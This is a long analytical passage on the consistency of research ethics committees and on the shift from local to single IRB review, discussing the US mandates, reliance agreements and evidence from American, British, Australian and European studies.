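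Many of the same people defended local review because it reflects the community's values, but none of them gave a clear example of communities whose values differed. This is telling, since an example would have supported their case. It isn't conclusive, because Klitzman had set out to study research integrity and local review came up along the way.

Boards also differ in how they use the members who are supposed to represent the community. Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* reports that some boards ask them to review whole protocols, while others only have them check that the consent form is readable. *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012), based on observation of 17 meetings, found that they were seldom a study's primary reviewer. Staff matter too, because they often decide whether a study is exempt. Robertson noted that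 board administrators include former ministers, nurses and lawyers, and that many have no relevant training.

It is harder to say which kinds of members make a board strict. In the survey by Shah and colleagues, a chair's profession, sex and years of experience did not predict the answers, and neither did having a paediatrician on the board. But chairs aged 60 or over had nearly six times the odds of putting a blood draw in a lower risk category, compared with chairs under 50. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.3 to 27, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

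### Luck

Members of the same committee often disagree. *Consent requirements for research with human tissue*, a survey of Swiss ethics committee members, found that respondents differed considerably on identical cases, and in one committee two members took opposite views on the wording of a consent form. A committee's decision may therefore depend on which members attend.

Suppose a board has 11 members, of whom six would approve a study and five would reject it. Seven members, chosen at random, attend the meeting, and approval needs four votes. Of the 330 possible groups of seven, 215 contain at least four supporters, so the study has a 65 percent chance of approval. If the board considered the study afresh at two such meetings, the decisions would differ 45 percent of the time (2 × 0.65 × 0.35). With nine supporters and two opponents, approval would be certain whoever attended. This kind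 of luck therefore matters only for contentious proposals, which researchers also tend to choose when they test committees.

Real boards discuss a study before voting, which may reduce the effect, or increase it if a persuasive member is away. In the veterans' survey, one board reached different decisions on the same study for two clinics. Trace and Kolstoe also found committees with similar minutes and different verdicts. They cite an earlier British study in which researchers who attended the meeting were more likely to get a provisional opinion instead of an unfavourable one, so a researcher's availability could affect the result. A proper test would give the same board the same proposal twice without the members noticing, which would be difficult to arrange.

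### Whether disagreement is wrong

The main objection to disagreement is that committees should treat like cases alike. In the American lung injury trial, one hospital's board waived consent, and only some of the others allowed relatives to give it by telephone. The protection patients received in the same trial therefore depended on which hospital the ambulance took them to. *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* (Schaefer, Laurie and colleagues, 2020) similarly calls it arbitrary and unfair if one board grants a consent waiver for a project and another rejects it.

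Edwards, Ashcroft and Kirchin replied to this kind of objection in *Research ethics committees: differences and moral judgement* (2004). They argued that some variation is legitimate because reasonable people can agree on all the facts of a study and still weigh its risks and benefits differently. McGuinness, in *Research ethics committees*, also denies that inconsistent outcomes are a sign of failure and puts more weight on fair procedure.

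I think this reply shows that two committees can disagree without either being incompetent, but it does less to answer the complaint about fairness. Reasonable disagreement makes variation easier to excuse without giving a reason to want more of it. Even if both answers on opt-out consent are reasonable, a mother can still ask why her baby's enrolment should depend on which one her local committee happened to prefer. Judges on an appeal court often disagree reasonably, and the court still issues one ruling.

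Friesen, Yusof and Sheehan (2019), in *Should the decisions of institutional review boards be consistent?*, argue that some inconsistency is worth accepting so that boards can take account of morally relevant factors. They describe a "decision-maker's dilemma" for anyone who must regularly make complex moral decisions. Following something like an algorithm guarantees consistency but leaves out many morally relevant factors, while using discretion lets those factors count but leads to inconsistent decisions. They compare research review with criminal sentencing. A judge who had to give every burglar three years would be perfectly consistent, but could not take account of a burglar being 18 and stealing food. They favour discretion, with safeguards to limit the inconsistency.

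In the burglar example, discretion is worth having because the judge responds to a difference between two cases. But when 12 committees read an identical application, every morally relevant fact in it is the same for all of them, so any split comes from the committees. The experiments therefore measure the downside of discretion but not its benefits, which would appear only if committees responded sensibly to differences between proposals. Robertson suggests a middle course, with default rules that a board could depart from only by a deliberate decision.

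### When communities differ, and when only the wording does

Suppose the neurologist wants to keep leftover blood for unspecified future research. Patients at her own hospital rarely mind. The second hospital mainly serves a tribe whose members once gave blood for a diabetes study and later learned that researchers had also used it in ways they would have refused. Her hospital's board accepts one general consent, while the second hospital's board requires new consent for each new use.

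The two boards' decisions are consistent with treating like cases alike, because the cases differ. We do not need to appeal to reasonable disagreement either, since boards with identical values could still make these two decisions. A single committee that knew the tribe's history could set both conditions itself.

Cases this clear may be uncommon. A rural chair told Klitzman that people in the area were harder to recruit than city patients, but the reasons turned out to be unfamiliarity with research and, for some, a three-hour drive. Using local differences to add protection is also safer than using them to remove it. In Shah's survey, 6 percent of chairs rated an unsedated lumbar puncture as minimal risk for sick children who had already had many of them, compared with 2 percent for healthy children. Presumably some chairs reasoned that needles were part of a sick child's daily life. By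 the same logic, researchers could expose children from dangerous neighbourhoods to more danger. The general consensus is that, to prevent this, "daily life" should mean a typical child's life.

Suppose the two boards agree about everything except whether the consent form should call the neurologist "the investigator" or "the study doctor". Many researchers' complaints are closer to this. Robertson cites a 52-site drug trial in which approvals took more than $100,000 of staff time, mainly because local boards wanted to add their own standard paragraphs to the consent form. Trial researchers interviewed for *Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* said inconsistencies in Britain, too, tended to involve subtle changes to wording or approach. One clinician suspected that committees felt they had to change the leaflets to justify their position.

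Patients who read either version of the neurologist's form have the same protection, so the variation is hardly unfair to them. But there is no good reason for it either, because no community has distinctive values about the phrase "study doctor". The cost of the variation is reason enough to use one form. The exception is wording that changes what people believe, like the sentence telling parents that babies might be safer inside the neonatal trial.

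The neonatal committees' split over opt-out consent is harder to judge than either of these cases. Nothing suggests that parents in the areas that rejected it had different values, and the question was important. The complaint about fairness and the appeal to reasonable disagreement both have some merit. A committee in this position owes the researchers at least a reason. The committee that rejected the trial without explaining what was wrong with opt-out consent in this case was at fault, whether or not its verdict was right.

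### Remedies that keep the committees separate

Several reforms aim to make committees more consistent without merging them. The evidence that any of them works is thin.

**Shared templates and criteria.** The English committees in the Health Research Authority's exercises already had shared guidance, a review form with ten ethical headings, and a matching template for minutes, but they still mostly raised different issues. Some minutes recorded "No issues were raised in this area" under a heading but listed an issue from that area among the reasons for the decision. Without a comparison from before the templates were introduced, we can't tell whether they helped a little or not at all.

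Detailed criteria look more promising than headings. The American animal committees agreed only about the animals' pain, the one aspect with detailed criteria. But this is only one result, and pain may simply be easier to judge than scientific value. Schaefer and colleagues propose that, for research using health data without consent, all applicants supply the same information and boards judge it against defined criteria. Shah and colleagues wanted boards to have data on the risks of research procedures and of children's daily lives, which would at least help with the antibiotic question.

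Standard forms cause problems when a study is unusual. The qualitative sociologists interviewed for *Standard bearers* described friction with boards whose standard language did not fit their work.

**Common training.** The Health Research Authority sends the results of its exercises to the committees that took part and uses them to plan training. It had run about 20 exercises by 2016, but they can't show whether committees improved, because each used a different proposal and contentious proposals lower everyone's consistency score. Sending one proposal to a group of trained committees and a group of untrained ones would be a much better test. American regulators have also had advice to consider mock protocols. A federal report quoted in AEREO's *The Problem* recommended them as one possible way to measure how well boards protect people. (AEREO is a consortium that studies whether boards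 work.)

Ohio State University has several boards. Its policy committee discusses inconsistencies it notices between them and decides how all the boards should handle the issue in future, according to *IRBs Strive to Improve Consistency of Study Protocol Decisions*. This is easier when one university controls all the boards involved.

If boards diverge because each follows its own precedents, they could share those precedents by publishing their decisions. *Opening Closed Doors* argues that publication would make boards more consistent and accountable, and would let researchers study them. Maryland already requires boards to let anyone inspect the final minutes of their meetings within 30 days of a request, with confidential material removed. Comparing Maryland's boards with those in neighbouring states would be an inexpensive way to see whether openness alone makes a difference.

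Minutes work poorly as precedent, though, because a busy board can't easily use them to find the relevant case and see why it was decided as it was. Seykora, Coleman and colleagues (2021), in *Steps toward a System of IRB Precedent*, piloted ways to summarise decisions for later use. In autumn 2026, AEREO's *Current Projects* still listed the precedent system as in progress, so there is no result yet on whether it reduces disagreement. The administrator who expected other boards to ignore her advice gives some reason to doubt that it will. If boards do start to follow one another's decisions, they will also repeat one another's mistakes.

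**Appeals.** Nobody else at an American institution can overturn a board's rejection, so allowing appeals to a different board would give researchers a way around an eccentric one. It would also make boards look more consistent than they are. If every board rejected a quarter of proposals at random, and researchers appealed every rejection to a second board that did the same, the share of proposals finally rejected would fall from 25 percent to about 6 percent. Pairwise disagreement in final outcomes would fall from 38 percent to 12 percent, although every board would still be deciding at random. Most of the remaining errors would be bad studies that a board had approved, because researchers do not appeal approvals and participants rarely know there was anything to appeal.

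## How single review works and what it has changed

The remedies described so far leave every committee in place and try to make their decisions more consistent. Single review instead gives the decision to one committee. But an American IRB office usually does much more than judge protocols, and a hospital that hands over the ethics review still has to do most of that other work.

### A trial at ten hospitals

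Suppose the neurologist wins a larger federal grant and plans to run her migraine trial at ten hospitals. She needs one board whose decision will cover all of them. The funding agency can name the board, or her hospital can propose one for the agency to accept. The board might belong to her hospital, another university or a federal agency, or it might be independent. Boards commonly charge for reviewing the protocol and again for each site, so she needs a quote before she writes her budget.

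*Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* (Green, Goodman and colleagues, 2023) describes a March 2022 workshop for people who run, fund or regulate research review. Participants said that many lead investigators did not know about the single IRB requirement or assumed that their own IRB would take on the review, and that the confusion surfaced just before the study was due to start.

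The other nine hospitals must agree to accept the board's decision, so each signs a reliance agreement. This contract hands over the review and, according to Columbia University's *Reliance Agreements*, records each institution's responsibilities. Single review doesn't speed up the separate site agreement, which *Pediatric specific challenges of the single institutional review board mandate* says covers reimbursement, insurance and intellectual property.

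The board also needs to know about each hospital. Johnson, Singleton and colleagues (2022), in *Key lessons and strategies for implementing single IRB review*, explain how the Trial Innovation Network collects this information. The network is a federally funded group whose three university boards had supported more than 70 multisite studies. Each hospital fills in a profile once, covering state laws, the consent wording it requires and the population it serves. For each new study, its research office reports on conflicts of interest, the usual standard of care, staff training and the results of safety reviews. The local investigator then explains how recruitment or consent will differ at that hospital.

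The board reviews the protocol together with the lead site. In the network, this took a median of 56 to 77.5 days, depending on the year. The board then adds the other hospitals one at a time, which took an average of 12 to 14 days each. The neurologist can therefore enrol patients at the quickest hospital before the slowest has finished its paperwork.

Most of the waiting happens before the board receives a hospital's application. The median time between inviting a hospital to rely on the board and receiving its application was 147 days in 2018 and 95 days in 2021. Even at the faster pace, the board's own review made up only about an eighth of the time needed to bring in a new hospital. (This is approximate, since it adds a median to an average.)

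Suppose a nurse at one hospital in the trial gives several patients twice the intended dose. The hospital reports this to the single board, which decides whether it was serious noncompliance and what should change in the study. But the board has no authority over the nurse or the local investigator, who answer to the hospital. The hospital has to deal with its own staff based on another institution's finding, perhaps without all the information behind it. It also has to know the board's deadline for reporting, because "promptly" can mean 24 hours at one institution and ten days at another.

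### Which jobs stay with the hospital

Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Ten years of Central IRB review*, describe StrokeNet, a network for stroke trials that divides the work in roughly the same way. Its central board is at the University of Cincinnati.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Approving the protocol and the model consent form | Single board |
| Approving each site and its lead investigator | Single board |
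| Judging reports of harm or noncompliance | Single board |
| Reviewing the use of private health records | Either, by agreement |
| Finding and managing staff's conflicts of interest | Mostly the hospital, though the board can add safeguards |
| Radiation safety, biosafety and pharmacy reviews | Hospital |
| Training staff and checking their qualifications | Hospital |
| Making sure the site follows the rules day to day | Hospital |

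StrokeNet's board used to approve every staff change at every site. In a sample of ten sites from one trial, 29 of the 48 changes the board approved were staff changes. Hospitals now check their own staff, and the board reviews only lead investigators and people who have declared a financial interest.

Many hospitals have trouble separating these jobs because one office used to do them all, often through one computer system. A hospital that cedes the ethics review still has to know which studies are running on its premises, whether the investigators are competent, and whether it has enough nurses and scanners. The easiest way to find out is to have the investigator submit the whole study to the local IRB office. Some offices then check the study against the federal criteria for approval, even though they had agreed to leave that to another board. The workshop participants felt strongly that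 many institutions did this unnecessarily. The neurologist's colleagues at such a hospital would fill in two applications and wait for two reviews.

Federal rules allow a hospital to carry out its own extra review, but that review no longer counts towards compliance with the Common Rule. StrokeNet tried to discourage such reviews by sending its sites a memorandum on what they should and should not review. The leaders of ADAPTABLE, a large trial of aspirin doses, had hoped to use one central board, but according to *Streamlining the institutional review board process in pragmatic randomized clinical trials*, many sites could not fully hand over their review, partly because their institutions had different policies. Some accepted another board's approval and then added an administrative approval of their own.

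### Reliance agreements and SMART IRB

Lidz and colleagues interviewed 102 people at 20 boards that had served as single IRBs. Ten of the boards belonged to universities, six were commercial or independent, and four were federal. Almost everyone agreed that reliance agreements were complex and difficult, and the time and effort they took may have been the biggest obstacle to faster review.

A reliance agreement has to establish who is liable, and whose insurance pays, if the single board makes a mistake and a patient at another hospital is injured. Institutions raised these concerns when HHS first proposed mandatory single review in 2011, according to *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model* (Hahn, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019). Small differences in policy can also take a long time to settle. Agreeing on consent language may require several rounds of changes and legal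 review.

Hospitals that often worked together began to sign master agreements covering all their joint studies in a region or on a particular disease. This helped within each group. But a hospital that belonged to several groups, or wanted to join a study outside them, had to deal with different terms each time, according to *The SMART IRB platform*.

SMART IRB, a national master agreement funded by NIH, opened in 2016. An institution signs it once and can then rely on any other member's board, or act as the single board for other members, without negotiating new terms for each study. Institutions can still choose some details, such as who reviews the use of private records, and they write down their choice. More than 1,300 institutions had joined by the time Linke and colleagues wrote. Separate contracts between every pair of them would have numbered about 844,000 (1,300 × 1,299 ÷ 2).

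A standard reliance agreement removes most of the negotiating, but getting it signed can still take months. When StrokeNet set up its own agreement in 2014, the first 161 trial sites took a median of 27 days to complete it. The network later replaced that agreement and encouraged sites to use SMART IRB, a national agreement, instead. Of the 371 sites it contacted, 247 had already signed the current version, but approval still took more than 100 days on average. Linke and colleagues attribute the delay to out-of-date contact details and a lack of urgency, since the old agreements had not yet expired.

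*The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* concludes that a common agreement and a federal mandate are necessary but not sufficient for efficient review. Boards still use different forms, software and procedures, so a hospital that relies on six boards has to learn six systems. SMART IRB has a committee for harmonising them, but it can only make recommendations, which many institutions have been reluctant to adopt.

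### From permission to requirement

American regulators allowed shared review long before they required it. The FDA's rules have let institutions rely on one another's boards since 1981, and in 2006 the agency issued guidance encouraging this for large trials. Many institutions held back because they worried that an outside board might break the rules, do poor work or miss something about the local community. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) also attributes their reluctance to confusion between the board's duties and the institution's. A hospital could reasonably refuse shared review if it thought this meant giving up control over everything in the table above.

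Federal officials concluded that encouragement would not change much, and turned to mandates.

| | NIH policy | Revised Common Rule | FDA proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2016 | January 2017 | September 2022 |
| In force | 25 January 2018 | 20 January 2020 for single review | Not in force |
| Covers | NIH-funded studies in which several American sites follow the same protocol | Federally funded or conducted research at more than one American institution | Studies of FDA-regulated products at more than one American institution, whoever pays |
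| Main exceptions | Categories set by NIH, and individual studies that NIH exempts | Research for which a law requires more than one review; research for which a federal agency documents that single review is unsuitable | Research for which a law requires more than one review; highly specialised products; lower-risk drug and device studies that need no application to the FDA |

The legal exception includes the laws of American Indian and Alaska Native tribes. If a tribe requires its own review of research on its members, the federal mandate does not override that requirement.

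The NIH policy and the Common Rule require single review for overlapping but not identical sets of studies. Suppose one hospital enrols patients, a second only scans them and a third only analyses their blood. Participants at the 2022 workshop thought the NIH policy did not require a single board for this study, because the three sites are not following the same protocol, but that the Common Rule might. They also thought separate local reviews might work better for a study like this, since the hospitals would be doing substantially different things and one of them would be doing only minimal-risk work.

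The FDA's proposal matters because industry pays for most of the trials the agency regulates, so the other two rules don't cover them. Until December 2016, the FDA could not have required single review of medical device trials, because federal law required a local committee to review them. The 21st Century Cures Act removed that requirement and required HHS to bring the FDA's rules into line with its own.

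The FDA expects its exception for highly specialised products to apply rarely. It would cover a device that only a few specialists in different cities know how to use, where no hospital's board could act for the others. The FDA also asked for comments on two further exceptions, one for populations whose needs a single board could not learn enough about and one for studies with few sites, which an advisory committee had suggested defining as five or fewer. The proposal does not specify who should choose the board, which in industry trials would usually leave the choice to the company seeking approval.

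In its main estimates, the FDA projected that the rule would save about $453 million a year and cost about $78 million, but the net saving could be anywhere from $87 million to $882 million. All the benefits counted are lower administrative costs. The FDA did not put a figure on getting treatments to patients sooner, or on any change in how well boards protect participants.

The 2022 proposal was still not a rule almost four years later, when HHS released its *Operation Trialblazer* roadmap in June 2026. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) announced the agency's part in the roadmap, in which HHS wrote that the FDA was "considering rulemaking" to require single review for multisite trials. In September the FDA launched another of the roadmap's measures, a pilot programme that pairs drug companies with research institutions to speed up early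 trials (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). In early December there was still no sign of a final rule on single review. Under the 2022 proposal's timetable, a final rule would take effect a year after publication and apply only to studies that a board first approved after that date. Even if the FDA published the rule now, industry trials could begin under the old system until late 2027.

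A rule would also fix only part of the delay that HHS complains about. The roadmap says that IRB approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add up to 13 months before a trial enrols its first patient, but not how much of that time is due to IRB review. Each hospital would still negotiate its own budget. Some boards wait for FDA clearance before they review a protocol, which delays trials at a single hospital too.

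### Britain and Australia

In Britain's National Health Service, one committee's opinion covers all hospitals, so they don't need reliance agreements with each other. Each hospital still decides whether it has the staff and facilities to run the study.

That step can take a long time. CENTER-TBI, a European study of brain injury, began enrolling patients in December 2014. In Britain, its protocol went to a national committee and then needed approval at each of nine centres. The whole process took between 58 and 535 days, depending on the centre. In 2016 the Health Research Authority took over many of the legal and compliance checks that English hospitals had been making separately, so these figures may not describe the present system.

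Australia's scheme, National Mutual Acceptance, is closer to the American one. Public hospitals in the participating states and territories accept an ethics review by a certified committee elsewhere, but each hospital separately authorises the research on its own premises. The governments have a standing agreement, so hospitals do not have to negotiate a new one for each study.

HHS admires Australia's speed and reports that trials there can begin fewer than 70 days after researchers submit a final protocol. It attributes this to Australia's notification system for clinical trials, which spares most trials a full review by the drug regulator. The short timeline is therefore little evidence of what mutual acceptance achieves.

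### What the cancer institute's board saved

In the best-known American evaluation, the health economist Todd Wagner and colleagues studied the National Cancer Institute's central board, which the institute set up in 2001 to review large cancer trials. They compared sites that used the board with sites that relied on their own IRBs. Trials started just over a month sooner, on average, at the sites that used the board, according to NIH's *Centralized Review Process Markedly Expedites Approval of Cancer Clinical Trials* (2009).

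The programme had a net cost of $55,000 a month, because the institute spent more on the central board than the reviews saved. Technology Networks, in a report with the same title, gives the saving as $717 for each initial review, about half of it in research staff's time and the rest in IRB staff's. If additional reviews had cost the board nothing, the programme would have needed about 77 more a month to break even (55,000 ÷ 717). Wagner's team thought that the board could save money if more sites joined, which is plausible, since most of the work on a protocol is the same for 20 hospitals as for 200.

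Sites chose whether to join, so those that did may have been better organised already. The researchers also relied on surveys for much of their information about time and effort, and only 60 percent of the research staff and 42 percent of the IRB staff they contacted replied. The month's difference is suggestive, but some of it could come from which sites joined and who replied.

The benefit may be larger after a trial has begun. The FDA cites another study of the same board, which looked at trials that had closed temporarily because of a major protocol change. Sites using the central board reopened in less than 48 hours on average, while sites using local boards took 40.5 days. A protocol can change many times during a trial, and under local review every change may have to go back to every board. Comparisons that cover only the first approval leave out these repeated reviews.

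### When single review costs more than it saves

Single review requires a fixed amount of work to coordinate the hospitals. Each hospital that joins also has to sign an agreement, describe itself and learn another board's system, but it avoids one ethics review. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much work that review would have been.

Suppose, for illustration, that a full local review takes 40 hours of staff time, joining a single board takes a hospital 25 hours, and coordination takes 60 hours regardless of the number of hospitals. For the neurologist's ten hospitals, local review would take 400 hours. Single review would take 325, made up of 40 for the main review, 225 for the nine other hospitals and 60 for coordination. With five hospitals, both systems would take 200 hours. With two, single review would take 125 hours and local review 80.

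Suppose instead she is running a low-risk survey, which each hospital could approve by expedited review in 10 hours. Local review at ten hospitals would take 100 hours, but single review would take 295. Each additional hospital would widen the gap, because it would spend 25 hours on single review to avoid 10 hours of local review.

Participants in the 2022 workshop described much the same problem. Most institutions complete expedited reviews in under two weeks, and studies that get expedited review rarely need protocol changes or continuing review. Green, Goodman and colleagues report that the extra work of single review often exceeds the work of getting each local IRB's approval. The participants judged this without counting the hours, but their judgement is credible because many of them ran the offices that do this work, and the workshop's organisers, who also run SMART IRB, had little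 reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

Johnson and colleagues suggest applying the federal mandate only to studies with, say, five or more sites. This would help small studies but not a minimal-risk survey at 20 hospitals. An exception based on risk would help that survey more, but it would also bring back some of the disagreement between boards. The veterans' survey described earlier was low-risk, and its boards still could not agree on how closely to review it.

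Nobody has a reliable figure for the total cost of the American mandates. Universities have bought software and hired staff, and research teams have hired coordinators, but Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that institutions had not documented these expenses well or compared them with the cost of local review. Some costs have also moved. Universities normally pay for IRB review out of grant overheads, but StrokeNet's studies now include the central board's costs in their own budgets. If a hospital drops local review but keeps the staff who did it, the system as a whole may spend more than before.

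### Why central approval was slower in Europe

CENTER-TBI seems to contradict the American results. Its researchers sent the same protocol to committees in 18 European countries, 11 of which began with a central review and seven with a local one. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* (Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues, 2020) reports that hospitals waited a median of 138 days for approval under central review and 50 days under local review.

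Much of this depends on what "central" means. Only five of the 11 countries treated the central decision as final for every hospital. In two others, each hospital then checked only whether it could run the study. In the remaining four, other hospitals' committees reviewed the whole protocol again, so studies went through both central and local review.

| Type of review | Hospitals with data | Median days to approval |
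|---|---|---|
| Local only | 10 | 50 |
| Central, with no further review | 16 | 98 |
| Central, then a limited local review | 15 | 104 |
| Central, then a full local review | 17 | 189 |

Full duplication was slowest. But local review was still faster than a central decision alone, so duplication can't explain the whole difference in speed.

The comparison is also less certain than the number of hospitals suggests, because the 16 hospitals in the second row reflect only five national decisions, which took 75, 83, 98, 114 and 233 days. France's seven hospitals, for example, all appear at 98 days because one decision covered them all. The local group is small too, and its one hospital in Romania and one in Serbia each received approval after one day. Without those two, the local median would rise to about 61 days.

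The gap remains after correcting for the double counting. If each country counts once, at the median for its hospitals, the typical country with central review took about 140 days and the typical country with local review took 39. The bigger problem is that no country in the study used both systems. Germany, with central review, took about 296 days and Switzerland, with local review, took 28, but these countries also have different laws, committees and research teams. France and Hungary classed the study as interventional, while most of the others considered it observational.

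The researchers caused some of the delay. In Norway and Denmark, committees spent about two-thirds of the time before the first approval waiting for the researchers to answer questions. In Spain, which used local review, they spent only 12 percent of it waiting. Slow replies would presumably have delayed approval in Norway under local review too. Finding out whether central review causes delay would require comparing similar studies in the same country under both systems, or following a country before and after it changed systems.

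The median wait at a hospital may also be a poor basis for comparison, because studies differ in how many hospitals they need. All seven French hospitals could start on day 98. In Spain, the three hospitals with data received approval after 69, 179 and 349 days. A study that needs only a few patients might do better in Spain, where one hospital could start 29 days earlier than any in France, but a study that needs all three Spanish hospitals would have to wait 349 days.

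### What nobody has measured

Researchers have measured how long single review takes, estimated some of its costs and collected opinions of it, which are mixed. Many investigators and review offices told the workshop's organisers that the mandate had moved work around or even increased it. Linke and colleagues regard their central board as a success, but they also run it. Even the evidence on speed is incomplete. In 2023, Green, Goodman and colleagues wrote that the resources and systems to test whether studies routinely started sooner were not yet in place.

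None of these studies measured whether single review protects participants better or worse. The FDA says its proposal would streamline review "without compromising human subject protections", and argues that extra local reviews would be unlikely to add protection beyond that of one board with appropriate expertise. This is reasonable if the board has the expertise, but whether single boards generally do also needs testing. CENTER-TBI provides no evidence either way, because no committee rejected the protocol and nobody assessed whether the changes committees requested made patients safer. Johnson and colleagues, whose own boards depend on the single-review model, warn against judging it by speed alone.

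Some of the missing research would not be very difficult. Someone could repeat Silverman and colleagues' check of consent forms against the federal requirements, comparing forms from multisite trials that began shortly before the NIH policy took effect in 2018 with those from similar trials that began afterwards. This would show whether single boards do better at one task specified in the regulations, though not whether fewer patients came to harm.

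## What local knowledge adds and how a central committee can get it

The strongest argument for local review is still the one the National Commission made in 1978, that a committee at the institution knows the conditions there better than a distant one could. Local context means the facts about a site's people, laws, staff and facilities that may bear on whether a study is acceptable there. Local context is the most common concern about single IRBs, according to *Local context review by single institutional review boards* (Morain, Bollinger and colleagues, 2024). The argument holds only if local boards know things that would change a decision, use that knowledge, and would find it hard to pass on, since otherwise a central board could just ask them for it.

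### Four kinds of local knowledge

Klitzman, Pivovarova and colleagues (2019), in *Local Knowledge and Single IRBs for Multisite Studies*, interviewed 103 people at 20 boards that served as single IRBs. (These are probably mostly the same interviews that Lidz, a co-author, used to study reliance agreements.) Many interviewees thought people exaggerated the importance of local knowledge. One chair said that nowadays "everybody has the same Starbucks". Others gave examples of local knowledge about culture and language, geography and economic conditions, the researchers, and the institution.

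One board reviewed studies that recruited in an area where many people spoke only Navajo. A study there needs translated forms and interpreters, which cost money, so researchers may be tempted to leave these people out. Knowing this would change who can take part, but probably not whether a board approves the study. In another example, participants had to take a drug with a particular high-fat diet. The menu had no fish, and many participants were Catholics who would not eat meat on Fridays. Anyone who skipped the meal would absorb less of the drug, which could make it look less effective than it was. A board that spotted the problem could have asked for a different Friday menu.

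The burden of taking part in a study depends partly on where people live. A participant in New York can take the subway to an extra clinic visit, but one in a rural area may have to drive for an hour and a half. The same payment can also affect people differently in different places. One chair imagined a team in the San Francisco Bay Area offering $100 at every site, including one in Mississippi, where $100 might persuade poor people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. But paying less in Mississippi would give poorer people less for the same trouble, so local knowledge doesn't settle what to pay. Unlike a board in Mississippi, a central board would at least see both sites.

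Local boards also know things about researchers that never appear in a protocol. A researcher may already be running 20 studies, or may have a habit of cutting corners that has never been serious enough to report. One chair kept a mental "turkey" list of researchers who were either well-meaning but clueless or always looking for shortcuts. A board that knows these things could monitor a study more closely, or doubt that the researcher should run it.

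An institution's rules about the wording of consent forms can affect participants' safety. For example, a hospital with a religious affiliation may not allow the form to mention specific methods of birth control. If the drug could harm a fetus, participants need to get that information from another source.

Differences in medical practice can matter more. Johnson and colleagues report that several of the Trial Innovation Network's studies compared a new treatment with usual care, which often differed between hospitals. The single board then had to weigh the risks and benefits separately for different sites. Suppose the neurologist's next trial compares her drug with whatever each hospital normally gives. Her hospital puts patients with frequent migraines on a preventive medicine, while a rural hospital in the trial gives them only painkillers. Patients who join at her hospital may give up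 a treatment that works, while those at the rural hospital give up much less, so the protocol could be acceptable only at the rural hospital.

So most of these facts would change a detail of the study or its consent form, but a careless investigator or a difference in usual care could change the decision about a site.

### The view from local boards

All 46 chairs, administrators and members Klitzman interviewed for the 2011 study favoured local review. None gave a clear example of communities with different values, but some gave good examples of local facts.

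The best example was a study of parenting skills meant to help young mothers who lived alone. The researchers planned to run it at a private hospital that accepted only patients with private means of paying, but the mothers who stood to gain most were poor and used public clinics. The protocol met almost every requirement on paper. The local board knew the hospital, saw the mismatch, and urged the researchers to advertise the study at other clinics and hospitals. A central board could have learned this by asking who the hospital's patients were, but nothing in the protocol would have prompted it to ask.

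Other examples were vaguer. One chair said that a board in another state could not have made as informed a decision about a study of asthma treatments for young black children, because the local board's members all knew what the children's lives were like. The chair did not say what difference this knowledge had made.

Interviewees also valued "curbside consults", in which researchers informally ask a board member for advice. One chair described telling researchers that they could not pay a pharmacist a finder's fee for identifying patients. Researchers often asked the same chair to let in a patient who just missed the entry criteria, such as one whose scan was three days older than the four weeks the protocol allowed. The chair refused and told them to rewrite the rule if it didn't matter. Such advice can prevent problems before a board votes, so a comparison of boards' decisions would not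 capture it.

Researchers are less likely to call a stranger at a central board for informal advice, and Klitzman points out that a federal official's answer would carry official weight that a colleague's does not. But a hospital can keep an adviser on site even if another board reviews its studies, so the need for informal advice is a better reason to have a local adviser than a local vote.

The interviewees had a stake in the question. The chairs and administrators drew at least part of their salaries from local review, and single review would reduce their authority. One chair, who had never served on a regional board, said, "I like the current model. I'm not sure why." The same chair also did research in a consortium and said that its members' boards mostly argued about wording. The interviewees' unanimous support for local boards is therefore weak evidence. Their examples are better evidence,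 because readers can judge whether the local fact in each one mattered.

The people who played down local knowledge in the 2019 interviews had the opposite interest, since their boards reviewed studies for other institutions. Klitzman et al. report in *When IRBs Say No to Participating in Research about Single IRBs* that 82 percent of the academic single boards they approached for this sample took part in some way, compared with 23 percent of the commercial ones, and that the four largest commercial boards all refused. There is therefore little evidence on how the biggest commercial boards handle local knowledge.

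### Knowing researchers and depending on them

A board that knows its researchers well also has to work with them. In one of Klitzman's 2011 interviews, an IRB director recalled a vice-dean who tried to use his position to get a study reviewed favourably. The board resisted and reviewed his later proposals more cautiously.

Defenders of local review can fairly say that the board had learned something about the vice-dean's integrity that a central board would have missed. But he could pressure the board only because he was a senior colleague, and a board that had given in would be unlikely to tell an interviewer. The extra caution could also turn into a grudge, and a researcher who once annoyed the board might face demands unrelated to the risks of the new study.

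Some interviewees at single boards considered distance an advantage. One chair said that a central board finds it easier to be objective because it doesn't have to worry about hurting someone's feelings.

Closeness may also make boards more protective. Many of the local interviewees felt a special duty to patients at their own institution, and an interviewee quoted in *Using Central IRBs for Multicenter Clinical Trials in the United States* said of research participants that "these are our friends and family". Klitzman replies that participants elsewhere deserve the same protection. They do, but people may still work harder to protect those they know, and neither set of interviews can settle whether this happens.

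Information about researchers sometimes reaches a single board. One chair said medical centres had called to warn the board to "watch out for this guy". But a phone call is easier to make than a written accusation, and a hospital that wants a study has little reason to put in writing that its investigator is careless. *Using Central IRBs* found that some institutions also worried about local information becoming public, including investigators' conflicts of interest. The most important local information may therefore be the hardest for a central board to get.

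However, the central committee does not need all of this knowledge. Under single review, the hospital still checks its staff's qualifications and can stop a study on its own premises. If hospital officials know that an investigator is unreliable, they can bar that person from running the trial and do not have to explain why to a board in another state. This does not solve the problem of dependence, because the officials may be just as reluctant as a local board to offend a colleague who brings in grants.

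### What local boards ask for

Few of the changes that local boards demand reflect local facts, which suggests that those facts don't often matter. In the veterans' survey, few of the demands concerned anything specific to the clinic. CTTI's *Single IRB Meeting Lit Review Check* (2021), a summary of research on single review, describes a similar result from a Parkinson's disease trial, which Ravina and colleagues studied in an article subtitled "local costs without local context". Of the trial's 42 sites, 37 used their own IRBs. Local review produced an average of 5.2 changes to the consent form per site, and 76 percent of them involved the institution's standard language. That leaves about 1.2 changes per site (5.2 × 0.24) that could have reflected the local patients or the way the site would run the trial.

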